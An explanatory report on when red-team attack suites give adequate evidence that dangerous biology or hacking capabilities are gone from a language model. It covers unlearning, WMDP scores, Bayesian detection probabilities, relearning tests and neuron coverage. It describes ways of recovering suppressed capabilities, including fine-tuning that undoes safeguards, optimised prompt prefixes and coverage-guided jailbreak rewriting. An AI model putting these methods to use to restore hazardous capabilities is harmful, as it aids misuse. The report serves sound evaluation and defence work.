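# When a red-team attack suite is adequate evidence that a capability is gone

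## What a failed attack shows about a removed capability

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Some of that text concerns virology, chemical synthesis or computer intrusion, and a model trained on it may become able to help people do serious harm. Developers have tried to remove such capabilities from their models. To support the claim that a capability is gone, they or outside auditors attack the model by trying to bring the capability back with specially written requests, further training, or changes to the model's internal workings. The full set of attempts, with their settings and budgets, is an attack suite.

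If every attack in the suite fails, the model may have lost the capability, or it may still have it and the attacks were too weak. The record of failures looks the same either way, so an auditor also needs to know how likely these attacks were to succeed against a model that still had the capability. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with programs that passed all their tests, and much of what they worked out applies here.

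### Removal, suppression and refusal

Capability removal means making a model unable to do something. One way is to keep the relevant text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. Their filter flagged any training document containing at least two terms from a list that another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. The strong version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version sent the flagged documents of the final phase to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation spent on training. However, it has to happen before training, so a developer who already has a finished model must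 train a new one from scratch.

Unlearning is training applied to a finished model to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give an example whose mechanics are worth following. They work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads a text. First they record the activations when the prompt describes the model as a novice in a hazardous subject, and again when the prompt describes it as an expert. The difference between the two recordings is a direction, roughly from expert towards novice. Training then minimises

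L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget is the squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and the original activations shifted in the novice direction, L_retain is the squared distance between new and original activations on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between them. Nothing in this formula measures whether the knowledge has left the weights. It rewards the model for processing hazardous text differently, which might or might not come to the same thing.

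A capability is suppressed when the model's weights still hold it but the model does not show it. Refusal is the most familiar case. Most developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but a model that declines to answer a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it. A suppressed model can also respond with errors or gibberish, which is harder to recognise as suppression because it looks like ignorance. Jain and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. In their view, it usually adds a thin "wrapper" over those capabilities, and a little more fine-tuning on a related task brings the hidden capability back.

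The field's vocabulary makes the distinction easy to lose. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", would reserve the word for procedures that guarantee a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data in question. Much published unlearning does not meet that standard. They class the method of Li and colleagues as obfuscation, meaning that it distorts the model's internal processing of certain inputs without matching what retraining would have produced. This report keeps the broader, everyday sense of unlearning because it is too well established to give up. But the objection is sound. The name of a procedure is not evidence of its result, so an auditor still has to test any claim of unlearning.

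### Measuring the knowledge and attacking the model

Most of the relevant studies measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues built for this purpose. Experts wrote questions on subjects that border on bioweapons work, such as reverse genetics and the history of bioterrorism, but left out anything they judged sensitive, so the test is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The preprint contains 4,157 questions across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; the published conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 and presents a method of the same family called RMU. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%.

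Any score has to be compared with that floor. Zephyr-7B answered 65.5% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly before unlearning and 29.3% afterwards, so it lost about nine tenths of its margin over guessing. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also tried 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public set both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public set tracks the more dangerous material. They infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference holds for a model that nobody has trained to score badly, but it is much weaker for one that has just been through unlearning. Yoon and colleagues say that WMDP measures whether a capability is suppressed, since failure to give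 the expected answer does not establish that the knowledge is gone.

An input attack changes only what the model is given to read, such as a rephrased question, a translation, an invented scenario, or a string of characters found by automated search. Anyone who can use the model can attempt one. A tampering attack changes the model's weights or internal activations, most often by fine-tuning. It requires access to the weights, or at least to a service that fine-tunes the model on request. Once a developer publishes the weights, everyone has that access, and the copies can't be recalled.

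Li and colleagues ran an automated input attack on one question from the biology set and one from the cybersecurity set, reworded so that the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, refused to answer. The search broke through the refusal in fewer than 50 steps. Against the unlearned version, it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing, which they call a signal of resilience. Running the attack on the original model was good practice because it showed that the attack could work, but it showed this only for refusal. The experiment included no model that still held the knowledge behind scrambled activations, so it doesn't show how often the search would succeed against one, which is the case that should worry an auditor of unlearning. It also used only two questions, too few to support a general conclusion.

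As a second check, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the right answer directly from the activations. It did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that the unlearning had not merely masked the information. This is fair evidence against simple refusal, because the activations of a model that was only refusing to answer might well still contain the answer. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of suppression, because training could rearrange the activations so that a linear classifier can't read the answer, while leaving much of the information in the weights.

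Tampering attacks tend to be harsher. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning could consistently undo earlier safeguards, including those designed to resist it, within several hundred steps. Their own filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text related to biological threats. An unlearned model and a filtered one can both score near 25% and pass a suite made up only of input attacks, yet respond very differently to fine-tuning.

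### What software engineers mean by adequacy

A software test runs a program on some input and checks the output. When the program gives a wrong output the test has found a fault, and when every test passes the engineers are where the auditor is after a run of failed attacks. (The words run in opposite directions: a test that passes corresponds to an attack that fails.)

Testing every possible input is infeasible even for a small component, as Dijkstra (1970) explained in *Notes on Structured Programming*. A circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests therefore covers a negligible fraction of the inputs and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". He proposed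 reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a closed box. Programmers can do this for their own programs, at least in part, but nobody can yet do it for the knowledge stored in a large language model, so auditors depend more on testing than programmers do.

Engineers kept testing software and began to ask which sets of tests deserve trust. In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a criterion for identifying thorough tests, which a program could pass only if it contained no errors. Howden soon showed that no computable criterion can do this for programs in general. Zhu, Hall and May, in their 1997 survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, describe how research then turned from ideal criteria to workable approximations. They distinguish two meanings of adequacy. It can be a stopping rule, which determines whether there has been enough testing, or a measurement,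 a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the testing improves. Examples of such measurements are the share of a program's statements that the tests execute and the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch. Fan, Gokkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, describe criteria of this sort as giving "a form of lower bound" on how effective a set of tests is.

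In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faulty programs written by language models, excluding faults that almost any test would reveal. They then drew sets of tests that met the usual criteria as fully as their pool of tests allowed. Depending on the criterion, these sets triggered only 32% to 39% of the faults, meaning that some test made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. They detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because the checks attached to the tests mostly expected the wrong output. The sample consists of hard cases by design, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary bugs, but they show that tests can meet the usual criteria and still miss most faults.

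An attack suite is adequate to the degree that it would have found the capability if it were still there. Software testers can at least count the statements in a program to measure what their tests cover. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 position paper, point out that the space of possible attacks on a language model has no agreed boundary, because any text might work and attackers may now alter the model as well. Automated search is also less effective on text than it was on images, where it reliably found the worst case. A suite therefore can't be checked against a complete list of attacks, but it is still possible to estimate how often it succeeds when the capability is present.

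### From failed attacks to a probability

Two probabilities determine how strongly a clean record supports the claim that a capability is gone. Let p be the probability, before any attack, that the capability is gone. Let d, the detection probability, be the chance that the suite recovers the capability if the model still has it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the capability is gone after every attack has failed. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) derives the same result for software, where the hypothesis is that the program has no fault.

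All the attacks can fail in two ways. The capability may be gone, with probability p, in which case the attacks are certain to fail, provided that the suite never reports a recovery where there was nothing to recover. This route contributes p × 1. Or the model still holds the capability, with probability 1 − p, and the suite misses it, with probability 1 − d, which contributes (1 − p)(1 − d). The probability that the capability is gone, once every attack has failed, is the share of the first route in the total:

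P(gone | every attack failed) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

A sceptic might start with a probability of p = 0.2 that the capability is gone. If the suite has a d = 0.5 chance of catching a surviving capability and every attack fails, that probability rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. With d = 0.9, it rises to 0.71. Reaching 0.95 from the same start requires a d of nearly 0.99.

| Prior probability that the capability is gone (p) | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
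|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Reporting d alone, as in "we are 90% confident that the capability is gone", is misleading because the probability that the capability is gone also depends on p. Bertolino and Strigini illustrate this with 10,000 programs, of which 200 are free of faults, and a test procedure that catches 95% of faulty programs. The 200 sound programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program picked at random from those that passed is sound with probability 200/690, or 0.29, although every one of them carries a "95% confidence". Some people object to Bayesian calculations because they need a starting belief, but the probability depends on that belief even when a report leaves it out. For an audit, p has to come from the record of earlier claims and defences,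 and d from trials of the suite on models known to hide a capability.

The formula assumes that there are no false recoveries, which takes some work to ensure. Ausvet's *Confidence of population freedom (NPV) for a surveillance system*, a calculator for judging from negative tests whether an animal population is free of a disease, makes the same assumption, which is tolerable there because somebody follows up every positive result to confirm or refute it. With language models, false recoveries can occur because fine-tuning on biology text may teach a model something it never knew, and because automated graders, as Rando and colleagues note, often count any answer short of a refusal as a success. If f is the chance that the suite reports a recovery from a model that has truly lost the capability, p(1 − f) replaces p in both places where it stands alone in the formula, and the result falls.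 When f is as large as d, a clean record provides no information about whether the capability is gone.

Grading also affects d. In Bertolino and Strigini's model, the chance that a test exposes a fault is the chance that the fault disturbs the program multiplied by the chance that the checker detects the disturbance. If an attack elicits the knowledge 90% of the time and the grader correctly identifies it 50% of the time, the detection probability is 0.45.

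The number of attacks enters the formula only through d, and how much it raises d depends on the attacks. If a suite contains T attacks, each with an independent chance t of recovering a surviving capability, then 1 − d = (1 − t)^T. Ten independent attacks with t = 0.2 give d = 0.89, and if they all fail, the probability that the capability is gone rises from 0.2 to 0.70. But if the ten are rewordings of one idea, and succeed or fail together, d stays at 0.2 and the probability rises only to 0.24. Even independent attacks add little evidence when each is very unlikely to succeed. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a program with a one-in-ten prior chance of being fault-free, tested by a method that has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing a fault on each try. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the program is fault-free is still about one in ten.

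## Stating what is gone, for which attacker, compared with what

Bayes' rule applies to statements that are either true or false, and "the capability is gone" is not yet specific enough to be one. Suppose a model scored 65% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 27% afterwards, and an attack raises its score to 40%. One auditor could count this as a recovery and another as a failed attack. They would then report different detection probabilities for the same suite, without either having made a mistake. The developer and the auditor therefore have to agree on the wording of the claim before anyone runs an attack. Otherwise, it is very tempting to set the recovery threshold just above the highest score an attack reached.

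### What a testable claim contains

"We removed the model's knowledge of dangerous biology" is hard to refute because it leaves open what counts as knowledge. The developer has to name a set of questions or tasks and a way of scoring the answers, and the scoring can decide the outcome. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find a string of text that would make an unlearned model answer WMDP-Bio questions correctly when placed before each one. The model got 53.9% of the questions right when its answer was taken to be whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out in words. A developer who reported only the lower figure could say that the attack had failed. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results across formats,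 arguing that a model that can still produce the information in another format has not unlearned it.

The developer also has to specify the attacker. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, match different measurements to different sources of danger:

| Who might bring the information out | What to measure | What the result tells an auditor |
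|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, by accident | Answers to direct questions | How often the model reveals the information unintentionally |
| Attackers who do not have the information and use crafted inputs or changes to the model's activations | Success rate of a sample of such attacks | Whether any of the sampled attacks work |
| The same attackers | Accuracy after fine-tuning on related material | Whether the weights still hold the information |
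| Attackers who retrain the model with limited computing power | Time or number of examples needed to relearn | Whether the model is cheap to make useful again |

A model might almost never reveal anything to ordinary users and still be cheap to retrain, so a good result against one kind of attacker may not hold for another. A description of the attacker should cover access (whether they can only send text, can pay for a fine-tuning service, or hold the weights) and the attack budget. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), from OpenAI, is a specific example. Its attacker continues to train the model, either to stop it refusing requests or to make it as capable as possible in one dangerous field. To maximise capability, the researchers collected specialised data, trained the models to use tools such as a web browser and a command line, and combined or selected among several answers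 to the same problem. A reader can challenge a description this detailed, for instance by pointing out a method it omits, but not one as vague as "We tested the model against a determined adversary".

The claim also needs to state what score counts as recovery. The number of questions limits how close to chance that score can be. With 157 questions, the size of each test set in Deeb and Roger's experiments, the 95% margin of error can reach nearly 8 percentage points. A model that is only guessing would therefore often reach a threshold set 3 points above chance.

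The model must also remain useful. Training can destroy a capability by wrecking all the others, and a model that produces only gibberish passes every test of removal. Deeb and Roger's main results cover only unlearning runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its original accuracy on the material it should have kept. The claim should include a limit like this, because developers can nearly always lower the score on the dangerous questions by accepting more damage elsewhere.

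A complete claim might read as follows, with invented numbers: "An attacker who holds the weights, 1,000 training examples that do not contain the answers, and 100 hours on one processor cannot raise the unlearned model's accuracy on a named set of 500 questions above 33%, in either answer format. A comparable model that never learned the material reaches 29% under the same attack. The unlearned model's score on a named test of general knowledge is within two points of the original model's." The wording is clumsy, but one successful attack would clearly refute the claim.

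### Absent from the weights, or too costly to reach

A developer who claims that the information is not in the weights at all needs different evidence from one who claims that it may be there but takes more resources to reach than the attacker has.

Deeb and Roger give a precise definition of absence. Take a question whose answer, Y, is uncertain before anyone looks at the model. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The process has fully removed the information if and only if

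I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a different history in which the founding took place in 1949 and every document gave that date. Train a model in each history and apply the same unlearning process to both. If the removal is complete, the two sets of weights do not differ in any predictable way. They may still differ, because training involves chance, but nobody could use the differences to work out which history a model came from. If the two dates were equally likely beforehand, there is one bit of uncertainty about the answer, and after complete removal that whole bit remains, however cleverly anyone examines the weights.

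The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. Any model that can identify the World Health Organization can rule out a founding date a million years ago, even after unlearning the exact year.

The right target for a multiple-choice score is therefore chance, not zero. A model that unlearning has taught to avoid the correct option would score 0% on four-choice questions, but anyone who noticed the pattern could find the correct answer by picking the option the model rated least likely. A score well below the 25% expected by chance is a sign that the weights still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

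No auditor can calculate this mutual information directly for a large model, because it involves many possible histories and the auditor has one model from one history. Deeb and Roger estimate it from the accuracy that an attacker can reach. If the attacker extracts answers from the weights that could not have been guessed, the information was there. If accuracy stays near chance, they say the mutual information is probably low.

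A claim that a capability is hard to recover is weaker than a claim that it is gone, but it might still be good enough. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making the information hard enough to access, and that a model could in principle resist every jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) with the information still in its weights. They worry that resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure and that researchers have therefore overestimated it. A claim of difficulty is also meaningless unless it specifies how much effort the attacker can use. O'Brien and colleagues specified this for their filtered models, in steps and tokens of fine-tuning, although they had designed the models so that the information would be absent.

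A claim about how hard it is to recover a capability also goes out of date when a better attack or cheaper computing makes information still in the weights easier to reach. This is tolerable for a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. It is more serious for published weights, where the claim has to hold against everyone who will ever download them. A claim that the information is absent from the weights does not go out of date in the same way, but an attacker who already has the missing texts can train the model on them.

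### Telling recovery from new learning

Fine-tuning can produce false recoveries, because an unlearned model may learn the subject afresh during the attack. The difference between recovery and new learning doesn't always matter to someone worried about misuse, since a capability that is easy to install is dangerous either way, but it does matter for any claim about what the weights contain.

Some researchers have tried to use speed to tell suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge, on the idea that a model relearns suppressed knowledge faster than it learns something new. Deeb and Roger object that speed has no reliable baseline. Suppose an unlearned model regains its old score after 500 steps of fine-tuning. It probably had a head start if a reference model (a comparable model that never learned the capability) needs 5,000 steps, but there is no sign of surviving knowledge if the reference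 model also needs 500. The reference model has to be comparable in its other knowledge as well as in size. An unlearned model that has kept its ordinary biology might learn dangerous biology quickly for that reason, and comparing it with a reference model that knows no biology would make this look like suppressed knowledge.

A proper reference is hard to get for large models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining without the unwanted data computationally infeasible for modern language models, so evaluators use proxies. Relearning speed has another weakness as a measure, because some defences are designed to slow fine-tuning, which makes relearning look like learning from scratch. Deeb and Roger tested one such defence, RepNoise, across a wide range of training lengths and learning rates (how far each step moves the weights). With the right settings, fine-tuning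 the defended model gave accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original.

Their remedy is to avoid teaching the tested facts at all. It works as follows:

1. List facts that the model knows, that unlearning should remove, and that are independent of one another. Someone who had all but one of them, plus the rest of the training data, should have no realistic way of guessing the last.
2. Split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
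3. Apply the unlearning method to the facts in both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.
6. Fine-tune the original model on T in the same way, test it on V, and divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's.

The reason for the split is that unlearning may have given the model a general tendency to withhold or garble a certain kind of answer. Fine-tuning on T pushes against that tendency. If the tendency also covered V, the answers to V should come back too, and they cannot have come from T, because T neither contains nor implies them. The split also lets the attacker fine-tune much more heavily than in an ordinary relearning test, where every additional example risks giving away an answer.

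The division in the last step is there because fine-tuning changes accuracy for reasons that have nothing to do with unlearning. It teaches the model the question format, for example, or damages it slightly. Giving the original model the same treatment means that both accuracies include those effects. Deeb and Roger call the result the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after fine-tuning on T / accuracy of the original model on V after fine-tuning on T

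Most of their experiments used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights. They built three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the first phase of training, on general text. The first set was 20th-century events and their years. The second came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with subjects grouped into categories that share little information. The third came from the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP, which they cut from 3,260 to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. Each set had five splits of 157 facts. They used four splits (628 facts) as T and the fifth as V, and ran each test twice, with a different split as V each time.

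The study tested three unlearning methods. The first was RMU, from Li and colleagues. The second, gradient difference, trains the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted material while training it normally on other text. The third trains the model on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, because real removal of a fact should not depend on its format.

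For all three methods and all three sets of facts, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Nor was this the price of keeping the models useful. On the set of years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material that the model should have kept fell to 25%, and accuracy on V after the attack remained high. These experiments concern missing knowledge and not refusal, and for knowledge acquired in pretraining they are strong evidence that the methods mostly hid it. (Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning behaved differently.)

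The recovery rate is easy to misread, however, because complete removal doesn't bring it to zero. Suppose the original model scores 60% on V after fine-tuning. An unlearned model that had lost the facts would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, for a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to an accuracy of about 53%, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score. An auditor who has a reference model can correct for this by giving it the same fine-tuning and subtracting its accuracy from both the numerator and the denominator.

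A low recovery rate is also less informative than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering the facts in T might not help recover those in V. They recovered facts from a model built to hide only some birthdays, but they describe their test as stricter than earlier ones, not as a guarantee.

The method also suits facts much better than skills. Learning the year in which Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help anyone know the year in which Pac-Man came out. But someone who solves half of a set of programming exercises will probably do better on the other half, because the exercises draw on the same syntax and habits and many of the same tricks. So when the capability is a skill, a model's improvement on V after fine-tuning on T may be ordinary learning. Deeb and Roger give coding as a case where it is hard to build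 a suitable T and V. This is a serious restriction, because several of the capabilities that worry people most, such as breaking into computer systems, are largely skills. For these, the auditor has to compare how the model and the reference model respond to the same training.

### When the attack supplies the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that new learning is a wider problem than most evaluators assume, and that it affects even attacks that don't seem to reveal the missing knowledge. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a collection of questions and answers. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions, and its accuracy on questions outside the training set improved significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no suppressed knowledge of these authors to recover. Feng and colleagues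 attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the questions, which are patterns that help a model choose the right option without knowing the fact.

This is a fair challenge to any test that fine-tunes on some questions and scores others, including Deeb and Roger's. If the correct options in T and V share some accidental feature, accuracy on V can rise even if no knowledge survives. (With ten questions per author, anyone repeating the TOFU experiment should also keep all ten on the same side of the split.) Running the complete attack on a model that never learned the facts checks for this problem. Deeb and Roger did so with randomly generated names and birth years, which the original Llama could not have known. Their best accuracy on V was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Some of the excess may come from reporting the best result over several learning rates and training lengths, which favours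 lucky runs.

That control supports the method, but it doesn't directly cover facts learned in pretraining, because no equivalent untaught model was available for them. Even so, accidental patterns probably don't explain results so close to the original's accuracy on three quite different sets of questions. Leakage might well have shifted the 88% by some points, though, so the exact figure is not a reliable measure of how much knowledge survived.

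Input attacks raise the same difficulty in a less obvious form. Łucki and colleagues had used an automated search to find a prefix of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared how much information the prefix could carry with how much the answers required. Choosing among four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes roughly

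1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

In principle, then, the prefix had room for the answers. But the search had used fewer than ten sample questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to more than a thousand others would have got into the prefix unless they came from a model that knew them.

Feng and colleagues also showed that a knowledgeable model can be the source of a useful prefix. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio questions until it had practically memorised them, then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a prefix. Placing the prefix before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as injected knowledge, but part of the gain could also come from better use of what the original model already knew, as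 small models often handle multiple-choice questions badly. Either way, nobody had applied unlearning to this model, so an auditor who saw a similar rise in an unlearned model could not attribute all of it to failed unlearning.

Running each attack on a reference model shows how much of a gain occurs without any prior knowledge. Feng and colleagues propose an "injection budget", a stated limit on how much information an attack may put into the model, although they admit that their ways of counting it are rough. For text that a model may have memorised, a neater check is to find the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce a passage exactly, then divide the length of the passage by the length of the prompt. A high ratio is strong evidence that the information is present, because most of the passage must have come from the model. A low ratio is inconclusive, because a model can know a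 fact without having memorised any particular sentence about it.

Evaluations can also underestimate an attacker. Feng and colleagues applied one unlearning method to multiple-choice questions and another to running text, then fine-tuned each model on both formats. Models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer carried out the unlearning may therefore look weaker than one who does, so the description of the attacker should include what they know about the defence.

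### What the Kimi K3.1 Pro figures support

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights the following month. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the cyber-related data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

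This is good evidence that the cuts lowered the score on this test by 9.5 percentage points, because it compares the released model with a version trained without the cuts. It does not support the claim that the capability is gone, since the released model still solves four out of five tasks. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The new training would have added about 57 points to that without the cuts and added about 48 with them, so roughly five sixths of the improvement remained.

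How Moonshot built the model helps explain this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that the company trained the finished K3 further. Leaving data out of that further training could limit what the model learned from it, but could not remove what K3 had already learned. Exploiting software flaws probably also relies heavily on the general coding ability that Moonshot wanted to keep.

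Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a different aim from removing the capability. Whether it succeeded depends on the comparison. On Moonshot's own test, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so by that measure K3.1 Pro added nothing new to what was freely available. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the released K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Moonshot may still have met its aim if "absolute frontier" includes closed models, because Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model and neither model completed the hardest network. If the phrase means the frontier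 of open models, AISI's result contradicts the claim that Moonshot met its aim.

A comparison with other models is also a poor substitute for a claim about the model itself, because the comparison can stop or start being true whenever a competitor releases a model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains how the AI company decided to release its Inkling models, focuses on the risk a model adds over existing open models. It still treats a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities as important but not sufficient.

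The two Moonshot scores don't show what an attacker could do with the weights. Showing that the lost 9.5 points are hard to regain would require fine-tuning attacks with a stated budget. Because hacking is largely a skill, splitting the tasks into T and V would not cleanly separate recovery from new learning. Moonshot could fine-tune K3 and K3.1 Pro on the same hacking tasks and compare how much training each needs to reach 90.5%, but K3 already solved a third of the tasks, so it is not a true reference model. The comparison would still measure how much training an attacker starting from 81% needs to regain the missing points.

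## Choosing attacks, and what coverage measures

Once the claim names an attacker and a budget, the auditor has to choose which attacks to run, and risks leaving out one that would have worked. Programmers look for such gaps in their tests by measuring coverage, the share of items on some list that the tests have reached. The usefulness of a coverage figure depends on what is on the list.

### Full coverage of a five-line program

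The following program splits a restaurant bill equally and lets one guest off paying if it is their birthday:

```
def share(bill, guests, birthday):
    if birthday:
        guests = guests - 1
    each = bill / guests
    return each
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. A test with a bill of 60, four guests and a birthday runs all five lines and gives the right answer, 20, so this one test achieves full statement coverage. Branch coverage is a stricter measure, the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that occur during testing. The "if" on the second line has two outcomes, and the first test produced only one. A second test, with the same bill and guests but no birthday, correctly gives 15 and brings branch coverage to 100%.

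The program still has a bug. If someone dines alone on their birthday, it subtracts the only guest and then divides the bill by zero. Both tests missed this because coverage records whether a line ran, not which values it ran on. Incomplete coverage would have been more informative. If the programmer had run only the test without a birthday, the third line would never have run, and no test could have revealed a fault in it. (Researchers disagree about how well high coverage predicts that a set of tests will find faults.)

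### What to count in a language model

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because what the network has learned is in its weights, and almost any input runs the same lines of code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested networks that classified images, steered cars and detected malware. For most of them, a single random input reached 100% of the code.

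Prompts are no better, since nobody can list all of them. Topics and languages are easier to count. If the claim names a set of questions, the auditor can check that the attacks covered virology as well as toxicology, and Spanish as well as English. But they describe only the requests, and leave out an attacker who alters the weights. Attack classes and levels of access include that attacker, but somebody has to draw up the list, and nobody can show that it is complete.

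Neurons come with a ready-made list, which is much of their appeal. A neuron is a unit of the network that computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons whose activations are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Four neurons exceed a threshold of 0 and one exceeds 0.75, so coverage is 67% at the lower threshold and 17% at the higher one.

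The threshold makes just as much difference in real language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 ordinary texts through several models. In BERT, an older model, these texts covered every neuron at a threshold of 0.25 and 83% of them at 0.75. In LLaMA-2, the figures were 97% and 37%. Once coverage reaches 100%, further tests can't raise it, however good they are. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought a network close to 100% coverage.

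One later measure, called NLC, uses no threshold and instead records how widely the activations spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more, with activations of 5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the smaller activations come first and 100 if the larger ones do. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when they have finished.

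### Neuron coverage on language models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, studied whether neuron coverage responds to jailbreaks. They ran 1,500 ordinary queries through four open models, then measured how much coverage rose when they added 500 more prompts. Adding paraphrases of the ordinary queries raised neuron coverage in the attention layers (the parts of a model that relate each word to the words before it) by 3.16% on average, while adding jailbreak prompts raised it by 15.23%.

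Jailbreak prompts raised coverage even in two of the four models, which had no safety training, so the increase may not mean that jailbreaks reach parts of the model that ordinary tests miss. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the prompts' unusual templates and instructions may partly explain the increase. They did not test equally unusual but harmless prompts, which would have helped to settle this.

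They also used coverage to guide an attack on Llama-2. GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreak prompts over five rounds, and each time they carried forward the version that raised coverage most. By the fifth round this had produced 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when they chose the version at random. The difference is large, but it comes from one model and five starting prompts, and it concerns refusal.

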